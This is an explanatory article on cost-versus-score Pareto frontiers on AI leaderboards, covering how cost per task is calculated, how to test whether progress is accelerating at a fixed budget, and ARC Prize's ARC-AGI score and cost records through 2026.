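# Cost-versus-score Pareto frontiers on AI leaderboards

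## What a cost-score frontier is and how to tell whether it is speeding up

An AI leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Most leaderboards give only the score. Some also give each system's average cost per task and plot cost in dollars on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, so cheap and capable systems sit towards the upper left. The systems that no other system beats on both cost and score form the Pareto frontier, which is the upper-left edge of the plotted points. The term comes from economics and goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on allocations in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

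A benchmark record can rise because someone built a better system or because someone spent more on running one, and the score alone doesn't show which. With both scores and costs from several dates, we can ask whether AI is improving faster than before at two cents per task, or only at ten dollars.

### Why leaderboards began to show cost

Much of the case for publishing cost came from evaluating agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent may call its model hundreds of times for one task, so it can cost far more than a single answer. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three published coding agents (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. These agents run the code a model has written and, if it fails the example tests,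 debug it, explore alternatives or have the model comment on its mistake before trying again.

The researchers compared these designs with much simpler ones. One called the model again, up to five times, whenever the code failed. Another did the same while gradually raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random. A third started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure. The version with rising temperature showed no statistically significant difference in score from the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than it did, and LATS cost over 50 times more.

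Repetition explains the result, because when a task comes with tests, a developer can raise accuracy without any new idea by sampling until something passes. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They concluded that evaluators must control for cost even if they care only about identifying clever designs. They allowed that the elaborate methods might help on harder programming work than HumanEval, which is easy by later standards, but the argument about retries would still hold.

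Kapoor and colleagues also saw problems with measuring cost in dollars. Prices can change overnight, and a large provider may charge less for reasons unrelated to its model, so researchers comparing training methods have good reason to avoid dollar costs. But a company buying a system needs to know the dollar cost, and substitutes for it can mislead. For example, the French developer Mistral had advertised its models with a chart of scores against active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token. On that chart, its Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one hosting company charged twice as much for Mixtral. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that evaluators publish token counts alongside dollar costs, so that anyone could later recalculate the cost at current prices.

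Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) followed, with cost shown by default. *About HAL* explains this from a buyer's point of view, questioning whether one per cent more accuracy is worth ten times the cost. Commercial evaluators also began reporting cost. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index, added a cost per task for every model.

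### From tokens to dollars per task

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers set token prices, usually per million tokens, and charge more for output than for input. Token price alone is a poor measure of cost. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains that each model family splits text into tokens differently, and that providers generally price by their own model's tokens. More importantly, models differ in how much they write.

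Much of that writing never reaches the user. Reasoning models produce intermediate tokens before they answer, and many have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as "low", "high" or "max", that raises or lowers the number. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives an early example from tests by Artificial Analysis. On the same seven benchmarks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 produced more than 44 million tokens, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason step by step before answering, produced about 5.5 million. At equal token prices, o1's output would have cost about eight times as much.

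Cost and score also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and retries failed steps. Some authors call it a scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the Princeton site, reports that both cost and accuracy differ drastically between scaffolds. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, uses two harnesses on the newest benchmark and reports their results separately. The Standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for preserving earlier reasoning and compressing long conversations.

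The cost of running an agent also depends on the price of cached input. At every step, an agent sends its model the whole conversation so far, most of which the model has already processed. Providers can store that part in a cache and charge less for reading it again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, normally charges 10% of the input price for such a cache hit, but 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. Writing to the cache costs somewhat more than ordinary input.

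Cost per task adds all of this up and divides by the number of attempts *N*, failures included:

$$\text{cost per task}=\frac{p_{\text{in}}T_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{write}}T_{\text{write}}+p_{\text{hit}}T_{\text{hit}}+p_{\text{out}}\,(T_{\text{reasoning}}+T_{\text{answer}})}{N}$$

Each *T* is a number of tokens, and each *p* is the price of one token of that type. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks once each with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic lists at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The token counts below are invented.

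| Token type | Tokens (millions) | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 2.0 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Cache writes | 1.0 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Cache hits | 20.0 | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Reasoning | 1.5 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Answers | 0.5 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Total | 25.0 | | $15.25 |

The cost per task is $15.25 / 50, or about 31 cents, half of which is for reasoning. If a higher effort setting doubled the reasoning tokens, the cost would rise to about 46 cents at the same prices. If the agent ran without a cache, so that all its input was billed at the full price, the cost would be 66 cents.

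Leaderboards calculate cost in different ways. Artificial Analysis weights each benchmark's cost by that benchmark's share of the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it takes token counts from providers where possible and combines them with live measurements of how often each model's cache is used. ARC Prize uses public retail prices and spends at most $10,000 on a run. All these figures are estimates based on list prices, and each has its own errors, so two sites can report quite different costs for the same model.

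### Dominance, and how to read the chart

One system dominates another if it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is strictly better on score or cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, which is standard. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates.

Four entries from the June 2026 announcement by Artificial Analysis make a small frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 on the Intelligence Index at $0.04 per task, GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78 and Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable at the time, 60 at $3.25. Every step up in score costs more, so none of the four dominates another. Claude Opus 5 arrived in July. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, gives it 61 at $2.03, against 60 at $2.75 for Fable 5. Opus 5 therefore dominates Fable 5. It doesn't dominate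 Opus 4.8, which scores five points lower but costs less. (The listed cost of Fable 5 had itself changed between June and July, which is a good reason to take all the points of a frontier from one snapshot.)

Frontiers tend to have few members. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an average of fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, and on the other eight a cheaper model scored at least as well.

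A stricter test also compares each system with random mixtures of the others. If system A scores 40% at $0.02 per task and system B scores 90% at $1.00, a user who picks between them at random for each task, with equal odds, averages 65% at $0.51. A third system that scores 60% at $0.60 passes the plain test, because it outscores A and costs less than B, but the random mixture scores higher and costs less. Kapoor and colleagues therefore required their frontier to be convex, which excluded GPT-4 used without an agent. They also counted an agent as beaten only when another was better on both measures by a statistically significant margin. The number of systems on the frontier depends on choices like these.

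The horizontal axis of such a chart is usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal cost ratios. On the Intelligence Index chart that Willison (2026) describes, costs run from $0.02 to $3, and the step from $0.02 to $0.20 takes up as much room as the step from $0.20 to $2. The logarithmic scale keeps the cheap systems from crowding together at the left edge, but it also makes large differences in spending look small.

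On a cost-score frontier, a "system" is a model together with its effort setting and its harness. One setting of a model may be on the frontier while another, which costs more and adds little to the score, is off it because a rival scores at least as high for less money. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws a line through a single model's results at several reasoning levels, and the line usually climbs and then flattens as the reasoning level rises. Other sites list every setting as a separate entry. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 takes the top three places, at "max", "xhigh" and "high".

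A straight upward line on a logarithmic cost axis can make a model look better than it is, because each further gain of the same size multiplies the cost by a constant factor. For example, a model might score 50% at $0.10, 60% at $1 and 70% at $10. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on the economics of AI, found such a line for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics problems, with output tokens on the logarithmic axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) treats exponentially rising cost as typical of brute force, though it allows that refined methods can have it too. The essay also ranks the ways a new model's line might improve on an old one's. A shift to the left, which makes every score cheaper by a constant factor, is "not bad", but a steeper slope or a higher plateau would be more impressive. This ranking reflects a computer scientist's priorities,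 and a business that pays for a million tasks a month may care a good deal about a tenfold cut in cost.

The same essay warns about comparing lines that don't overlap. When OpenAI's o3 appeared, it scored far higher than o1 on ARC-AGI, but its cheaper run had used over 10 times as much computation as o1's cheapest run, and its more expensive run over 1,000 times as much. Many readers took the whole difference in scores as progress, although nobody outside OpenAI could see how the two models compared at equal cost.

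### Two readings and three movements

Anyone who wants to follow a frontier over time has to hold one axis still. To follow the cost of a fixed score, one picks a score *s* and looks up the lowest cost per task at which any system reaches it on date *t*. To follow the score at a fixed budget, one picks a budget *b* and looks up the best score that any system reaches at or below that cost:

$$C(s,t)=\min\{c_i : s_i\ge s\},\qquad S(b,t)=\max\{s_i : c_i\le b\}$$

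Here *i* indexes the systems available at date *t*, with costs *c* and scores *s*. Both readings are in use. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts cost per task over time at fixed capability thresholds, and Gundlach and colleagues run the analysis in both directions.

A frontier can move in three ways over time. The same score can become cheaper, the same budget can buy a higher score, and new systems can extend the frontier to levels of spending where it had no points before. One model often brings both of the first two changes. According to Willison, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index at the end of July 2026, at roughly $0.028 per task. V4 Pro had scored six points lower in June at $0.04 per task, and other models with scores near 50 cost about ten times as much as V4 Flash.

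A six-point rise in score and a tenfold fall in cost can describe the same shift in the frontier, and the frontier's slope determines how one converts to the other. If ten times the spending adds 10 points, then a rise of 10 points at every budget cuts the cost of reaching a given score by a factor of 10. On a flatter stretch, where ten times the spending adds only 2 points, the same rise cuts the cost by a factor of 100,000. Very large falls in cost can therefore come from a part of the frontier where extra spending added almost nothing to the score, so interpreting them requires knowing the slope.

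A chart of record scores does not show the frontier extending to higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year on benchmarks of science questions, mathematics and programming, while the cost of running the record-holding models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once. In their illustration, the price of computation falls tenfold, but the next small gain in performance needs a hundred times more computation, so the best system costs ten times as much to run. Someone with a fixed budget would have seen only part of the progress that the record scores suggest.

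### A test for acceleration

Progress accelerates when its rate rises from one period to the next. Two dates give one rate, so a test needs at least three. Let *S*₀, *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the best scores within one budget on three dates, and let *g* be the scale on which one measures them:

$$r_1=\frac{g(S_1)-g(S_0)}{t_1-t_0},\qquad r_2=\frac{g(S_2)-g(S_1)}{t_2-t_1}$$

There is acceleration at that budget, on that scale, if *r*₂ is larger than *r*₁.

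The obvious scale is percentage points, but near the 100% ceiling even a much better system can gain only a few. A common alternative is the logit, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) for a score *p* between 0 and 1, which stretches differences near both ends. On the logit scale, the step from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of failures, counts for as much as the step from 50% to 68%. Gundlach and colleagues use it because scores have fixed bounds and because earlier studies found that benchmark performance follows an S-shaped curve as computation grows. However, the logit is undefined at 0% and 100%, and close to those limits solving one more or one fewer task can change it a lot. Composite indices and preference ratings aren't percentages of tasks solved, so they need a separate choice of scale.

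The following invented example shows how much the result depends on these choices. It gives the best scores at three budgets on three dates, each a year apart.

| Budget per task | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gains in points | Gains in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 40% | 55% | 75% | 15, then 20 | 0.61, then 0.90 |
| $0.10 | 55% | 70% | 85% | 15, then 15 | 0.65, then 0.89 |
| $10 | 72% | 90% | 95% | 18, then 5 | 1.25, then 0.75 |

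At $10, progress slows on both scales. The gain falls from 18 points to 5, and the ceiling alone doesn't explain this, because the gain in logits, which allow for the ceiling, also falls. At $0.02, progress speeds up on both scales. At $0.10, it is steady in points but accelerates in logits. Based on this table, the claim that "AI progress is accelerating" is true of the cheapest systems and false of the most expensive, and for the rest it depends on the scale.

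Whether the gap between rich and poor users narrows or widens also depends on the scale. Between the first year and the third, the gap between the $10 and $0.02 budgets shrinks from 32 points to 20, but in logits it grows from 1.35 to 1.85.

The same table gives another answer when read for the cost of a fixed score. If these are the only systems on offer, a score of 70% costs $10 in the first year, ten cents in the second and two cents in the third. The cost falls a hundredfold and then fivefold, a clear slowdown, even though progress among the two-cent systems sped up over the same years. Part of the slowdown comes from the coarse grid, which has no systems below two cents. Real leaderboards have similar gaps, and the chosen threshold can fall just above or just below a cheap model's score.

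If another system in the third year scored 98% at $300 per task, the table would not change, because all its budgets are below $300. But the record scores for the three years would now be 72%, 90% and 98%, which are gains of 1.25 and then 1.69 logits. The record would appear to accelerate even though progress at $10 has slowed, entirely because the frontier now extends to higher spending.

A claim of acceleration therefore needs at least three dates, a stated budget and a stated scale. It also needs a lot of data, because any error in the middle score counts twice, at the end of one period and the start of the next. If each year's score at $0.02 came from a fresh sample of 100 tasks, the difference between the two yearly gains would have a standard error of about 12 points, more than twice the 5-point acceleration in the table. Using the same tasks every year reduces this error, because hard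 tasks tend to stay hard. Averaging repeated runs also reduces it. ARC Prize publishes single runs, so a small change of pace between two of its records could easily be chance.

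## ARC Prize's score-and-cost records

ARC Prize set its first spending limit in June 2024 and began requiring cost in its results that December. Its records are useful for tracking how a frontier moves because one organisation has run the tests on fixed sets of puzzles throughout. However, the records have gaps, and ARC Prize has revised the best-known cost figure twice.

### What the three benchmarks ask

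The AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) describes its tasks, each of which shows three to five pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid, for example by reflecting shapes across a line. The solver must work out the rule and produce the exact output for a new input, with two attempts and no partial credit. The tasks require no specialist knowledge. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar, so a system that succeeds only at enormous expense counts for less.

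ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules harder. Many tasks require several steps, each depending on the result of the last, and some rules change with the context. Vahdati and colleagues report that in tests with more than 400 people, the average person solved 60% of the tasks, while panels of experts solved all of them.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A system has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by playing. ARC Prize released a preview with six games in July 2025 and the full benchmark in March 2026. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, rather than measuring the share of games won. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How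 two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored about 48%.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

Testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set for these tests. It doesn't publish the tasks and requires each provider to agree not to keep the data, though it admits that some may leak over time. ARC Prize reserves the fully private set, which fewer people see, for its competition.

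The first results showed why a hidden set was necessary. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the winning program from a 2020 competition scored 39% on the public tasks but 17% on the semi-private ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and 14%, respectively. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether the public tasks were easier or whether developers had fitted their systems to them, knowingly or not.

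On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model receives the task and returns a grid, without web search or code execution. The semi-private sets contain only 100 tasks for ARC-AGI-1, 120 for ARC-AGI-2 and 55 games for ARC-AGI-3. A single run on 100 tasks has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring systems are weak evidence that one is better.

The $10,000 cap on a run also limits the cost axis to $100 per task on ARC-AGI-1, $83 per task on ARC-AGI-2 and $182 per game on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize has exceeded the cap more than once, and some of its most famous results come from those runs.

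### The first spending limit

ARC Prize limited spending because a programmer with unlimited computation could solve ARC-AGI-1 by brute force, searching through huge numbers of candidate programs until one fitted the examples. The 2024 leaderboard allowed internet access and any amount of computing power, but entrants could spend no more than $10,000. ARC Prize offered to refund up to $2,500 of the cost of verifying a record, and hoped the gap between the refund and the limit would encourage entrants to economise.

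The best early entry was a search of this kind, guided by a language model. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write and revise thousands of Python programs per task, and scored 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o alone scored 5%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* now lists the cost of Greenblatt's entry as $40,000, or $400 per task if all of it was spent on the 100 semi-private tasks. This cost is four times the limit, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. By December 2024, Jeremy Berman had reached 53.6% for $2,900, or $29 per task, using a genetic algorithm to produce better programs from earlier ones.

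### What the o3 preview cost

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published ARC-AGI results for a preview of OpenAI's o3, tested at two levels of computation at OpenAI's request. At the lower level, the system produced 6 samples per task and scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. At the higher level, it produced 1,024 samples per task and scored 87.5%. The 12-point gain took about 170 times as many tokens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set.

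Estimates of the higher setting's cost per task include $3,000, $3,400 and $4,500 because OpenAI had set no price for the model and ARC Prize had to use other models' prices. The token counts have stayed the same, at 33.5 million for the lower setting and 5.7 billion for the higher, so readers can calculate the cost at each price.

Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded on launch day a cost of $6,677 for the lower setting on the 400 public tasks. That run used 111 million tokens, so the launch price was about $60 per million. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model, in March 2025, and then to o3-pro's price of $80 per million in December 2025.

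| Price in use | Per million tokens | Lower setting, per task | Higher setting, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro, from March 2025 | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro, from December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The $3,400 figure is therefore the higher setting at the launch price, and $3,000 looks like a looser rounding of the same estimate. ARC Prize now gives $4,560, usually shortened to $4,500, and that is the figure to use. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second benchmark, gives $200 and $20,000 for the two settings. The $200 matches o1-pro's price, but the $20,000 matches none of the three prices. One row of ARC Prize's table, for the lower setting on the public tasks, still shows $66,772, which would be about $8,900 at $80 per million tokens.

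These revisions moved the system's point on the chart tenfold to the right and then most of the way back, although the system itself had not changed. They also affected whether the lower setting met the $10,000 rule, since its semi-private run cost about $2,000 at the launch price, $20,100 at o1-pro's price and $2,680 at o3-pro's. The tested system has no correct retail price, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. The released version scored considerably lower on these puzzles, with 60.8% at its high effort setting, but was far cheaper at $0.50 per task.

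### 2025: one frontier and one near-total failure

By June 2025, every major developer had a reasoning model, and ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed the models' scores and costs in two tables. On ARC-AGI-1, the results formed a clear frontier. Grok 3 Mini scored 16.5% for about one cent per task, Gemini 2.5 Flash 33.3% for under four cents, o4-mini 58.7% for 41 cents, and the released o3 60.8% for 50 cents. The next model on the frontier was the o3 preview, which scored 75.7% and was then listed at $200 per task.

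Nine of the fourteen systems in that table were on the frontier. Claude Opus 4, which scored 35.7% for $1.25, was not. Neither was o3-pro, which cost eight times as much as o3 and scored 1.5 points less, though a score difference that small could easily be chance.

No system did well on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4 scored highest, with 8.6% at $1.93 per task. o3 scored 6.5% at $0.83, but a two-point gap on 120 tasks is too small to rank the two. Scores in March had been even lower. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists o1-pro at 1% for $200 per task and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.3% for less than half a cent, compared with a human panel's average of 60% for $17. o1-pro scored no higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash despite costing 50,000 times as much. ARC Prize sensibly concluded that ARC-AGI-1 was better for comparing efficiency and ARC-AGI-2 was better for spotting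 a real advance in capability.

The first large gains on ARC-AGI-2 came from people who built search procedures around existing models. In September 2025, Eric Pang's system, in which a language model builds up a library of programs, scored 26.0% for $476, or about $4 per task. Berman's system, which evolved instructions in plain English, scored 29.4% for $3,648, or about $30 per task. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task without an added search procedure.

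Refinement loops also worked on the new model, Gemini 3 Pro. A refinement loop has a model propose a solution, checks it against the examples and feeds the errors back for another try. ARC Prize (2025) verified that a company called Poetiq used such a loop to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost rose from $0.81 to about $30 per task. The best ordinary commercial model then, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Paying for repeated attempts thus extended the frontier to higher costs and scores, and the following year's models reached those scores without the loop.

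### Kaggle's compute-limited entries

ARC Prize also runs a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, under much tighter limits. Entries run on the private set without internet access, so they can't use models available only from their developers' servers. ARC Prize gave each entry a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the contest. The second-placed team scored 16.5%. NVARC combined a model that keeps training on each puzzle's examples with a tiny network that improves its answer over repeated passes. No commercial system in the June table had scored above 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task or less.

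The Kaggle result shows how much a specialised system can do with little money, but its cost isn't directly comparable with a commercial model's. Kaggle's figure covers rented computer time and excludes any developer's margin. It also excludes preparation, whereas a commercial model's price has to help pay for its training. Vahdati and colleagues note that the winning teams needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic practice puzzles. The test sets differ too, since Kaggle uses the private tasks.

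Small models aren't necessarily cheap. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with only 27 million parameters, scored 2.0% on the semi-private set for $201, or $1.68 per task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 5.9% for less than a third of the cost.

The competition's grand prize required 85% on the private set at roughly $2.50 per task. Nobody won it in 2025.

### Did the cost fall 390-fold in a year?

In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task. A year earlier, the o3 preview had scored 87.5% at $4,560 per task. Dividing one cost by the other gives 392, the source of the often-repeated claim that efficiency improved 390-fold in a year. But the ratio depends on which price is used for o3. It would be 294 with o3's launch price and about 2,900 with o1-pro's price.

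Vahdati and colleagues report the 390-fold fall in cost with a more serious caveat, that it "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism". The higher o3 setting cost 170 times as much as the lower one and scored 12 points more. The lower setting, at $27, cost only 2.3 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro, and multiplying the two ratios gives the whole 390. Starting the comparison from the higher setting, on a very flat stretch of the curve, inflates the fall in cost. GPT-5.2 Pro did have to make up those 12 points by other means, so the gain was real, but the 390-fold figure doesn't measure how much cheaper ordinary use of AI became.

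The lower o3 setting, which scored 75.7% at $27 per task, is a better starting point. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per task in November 2025. The cost per task fell 54-fold in eleven months for effectively the same score, since the difference is less than one task in 100. The fall would be 41-fold at o3's launch price.

Costs for higher scores fell quickly over the following months. These are the leading ARC-AGI-1 results from that winter:

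| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The last row comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Gemini 3.1 Pro dominates the other three systems and costs 1/22 as much as GPT-5.2 Pro did a few months earlier.

Part of this progress may come from familiarity with the puzzles. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the correct ARC colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training had probably included a lot of ARC data, intentionally or not, and that developers could now overfit even a benchmark with hidden tasks if those tasks resembled the public ones. It couldn't say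 how much this had raised scores. Familiarity would presumably cut costs too, since a model trained on the format needs less exploration, so falling costs on ARC-AGI-1 may overstate the fall on unfamiliar puzzles.

### The best score at three budgets

The tables below give the best verified score at or below $0.10, $1 and $10 per task, and the record at any cost. A dash means that none of the publications named above reports a score at a cost in that range for that date. Each score listed under a cost limit is a lower bound, because ARC Prize tests many systems at several effort levels and a better result may exist.

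**ARC-AGI-1**

| Date | Up to $0.10 | Up to $1 | Up to $10 | Record at any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | — | — | — | 43% (Greenblatt, about $400) |
| December 2024 | — | — | — | 87.5% (o3 preview, $4,560) |
| June 2025 | 33.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash, $0.04) | 60.8% (o3, $0.50) | 60.8% (o3, $0.50) | 87.5% (o3 preview, $4,560) |
| Nov.–Dec. 2025 | 48.5% (Grok 4 Fast, $0.03) | 75% (Gemini 3 Pro, $0.49) | 75% (Gemini 3 Pro, $0.49) | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro, $11.64) |
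| Early 2026 | — | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, $0.52) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, $0.52) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, $0.52) |
| July 2026 | — | — | — | 98.5% (Claude Fable 5, no cost given) |
| November 2026 | — | — | — | 98.5% (several models, no cost given) |

**ARC-AGI-2**

| Date | Up to $0.10 | Up to $1 | Up to $10 | Record at any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.004) | 1.3% (same) | 1.3% (same) | 1.3% (same) |
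| June 2025 | 1.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.004) | 6.5% (o3, $0.83) | 8.6% (Claude Opus 4, $1.93) | 8.6% (Claude Opus 4, $1.93) |
| December 2025 | — | 31% (Gemini 3 Pro, $0.81) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, $2.20) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, no cost given) |
| Early 2026 | — | — | — | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, $13.62) |
| July 2026 | — | — | — | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, no cost given) |
| November 2026 | — | — | — | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, no cost given) |

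The $1 and $10 columns each have at least three dated entries, the minimum for a test of acceleration, but the ten-cent column doesn't. The results also depend heavily on the choice of budget. GPT-5.2 Pro exceeds the $10 limit by $1.64 on ARC-AGI-1, and Gemini 3 Deep Think exceeds it by $3.62 on ARC-AGI-2. With a $15 limit, the best ARC-AGI-1 score in December 2025 would be 90.5% instead of 75%, and the empty ARC-AGI-2 cell for early 2026 would contain 84.6%.

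The later rows have dashes because ARC Prize's *Results* gives scores but no costs for dozens of models between June and November 2026. On ARC-AGI-1, ten of those models share a score of 98.5%, so the benchmark has little left to measure. On ARC-AGI-2, the leading score rose from 89.2% in June (Claude Fable 5) to 92.5% in July and 95.8% in November.

Descriptions of these models' costs are vaguer. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that family's cost per task negligible and described it as a new Pareto frontier. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model cost slightly more than earlier leaders with similar scores.

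Scores at the low-cost end probably also rose a lot in 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which costs about three cents per task on the Intelligence Index, scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of July, above Poetiq's 54% in December 2025. An updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 78.1% in October. But a model's cost on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict its cost on another, so neither result can go in the table.

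### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

Games cost far more to run than grid puzzles because every action requires another call to the model. Claude Opus 4.8 set a record in June 2026 by scoring 1.5% for about $10,000, or roughly $180 per game. The run went slightly over the limit, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a maximum cost per game for future runs. ARC Prize also rewrote its instructions to make clearer that models could carry notes from one action to the next. It didn't retest the six models it had already run, since that would have cost about $40,000, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

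ARC-AGI-3 scores were very low until GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Those two models often identified what an action did but failed to infer a general rule from it, or mistook a game for one from their training data.

OpenAI objected that ARC Prize's standard harness was holding its model back. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model lost its reasoning after each action in this set-up. When OpenAI reran the public games with its own service's features for keeping that reasoning and compressing long conversations, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that it used the same set-up for everyone's official scores to keep comparisons fair.

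ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra when it was released in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The table lists all twelve runs and their cost per game, which is the total cost divided by 55 games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $475 per game | 98.6%, $315 per game |
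| Xhigh | 59.3%, $678 | 98.4%, $330 |
| High | 54.8%, $740 | 99.9%, $342 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $874 | 98.4%, $351 |
| Low | 17.5%, $694 | 98.0%, $387 |
| None | 35.2%, $905 | 96.7%, $426 |

Both columns show the same model, and the difference comes from what each harness carries over between actions. Suppose Astra infers on its tenth action that a certain tile rotates a wall. With the Standard harness, that finding is available on the eleventh action only if Astra wrote it down. Astra took good notes, using a compact shorthand it invented for positions, controls and plans, but they could still miss something that mattered later. With the Provider Adapter harness, the reasoning itself carries over.

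Better memory also explains much of the saving, since a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter was therefore cheaper at every effort level.

Cost also tends to fall as effort rises, the reverse of the usual pattern. With the Standard harness, the maximum setting had both the highest score and the lowest cost, so it dominates the other five. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that reasons more before each move probably needs fewer moves, and every extra move means paying for another call. Each result comes from a single run, which may be why the "low" setting scored only half as much as no reasoning at all.

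The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same conditions, which suits a comparison between models. The Provider Adapter comes closer to what an OpenAI customer could use. A frontier should use scores from only one of them, because a chart that mixed them could show progress that came only from a change of software. This problem affects comparisons of ARC-AGI-3 scores over time, since ARC Prize lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column. The first is a Standard result, and the second matches the Provider Adapter run.

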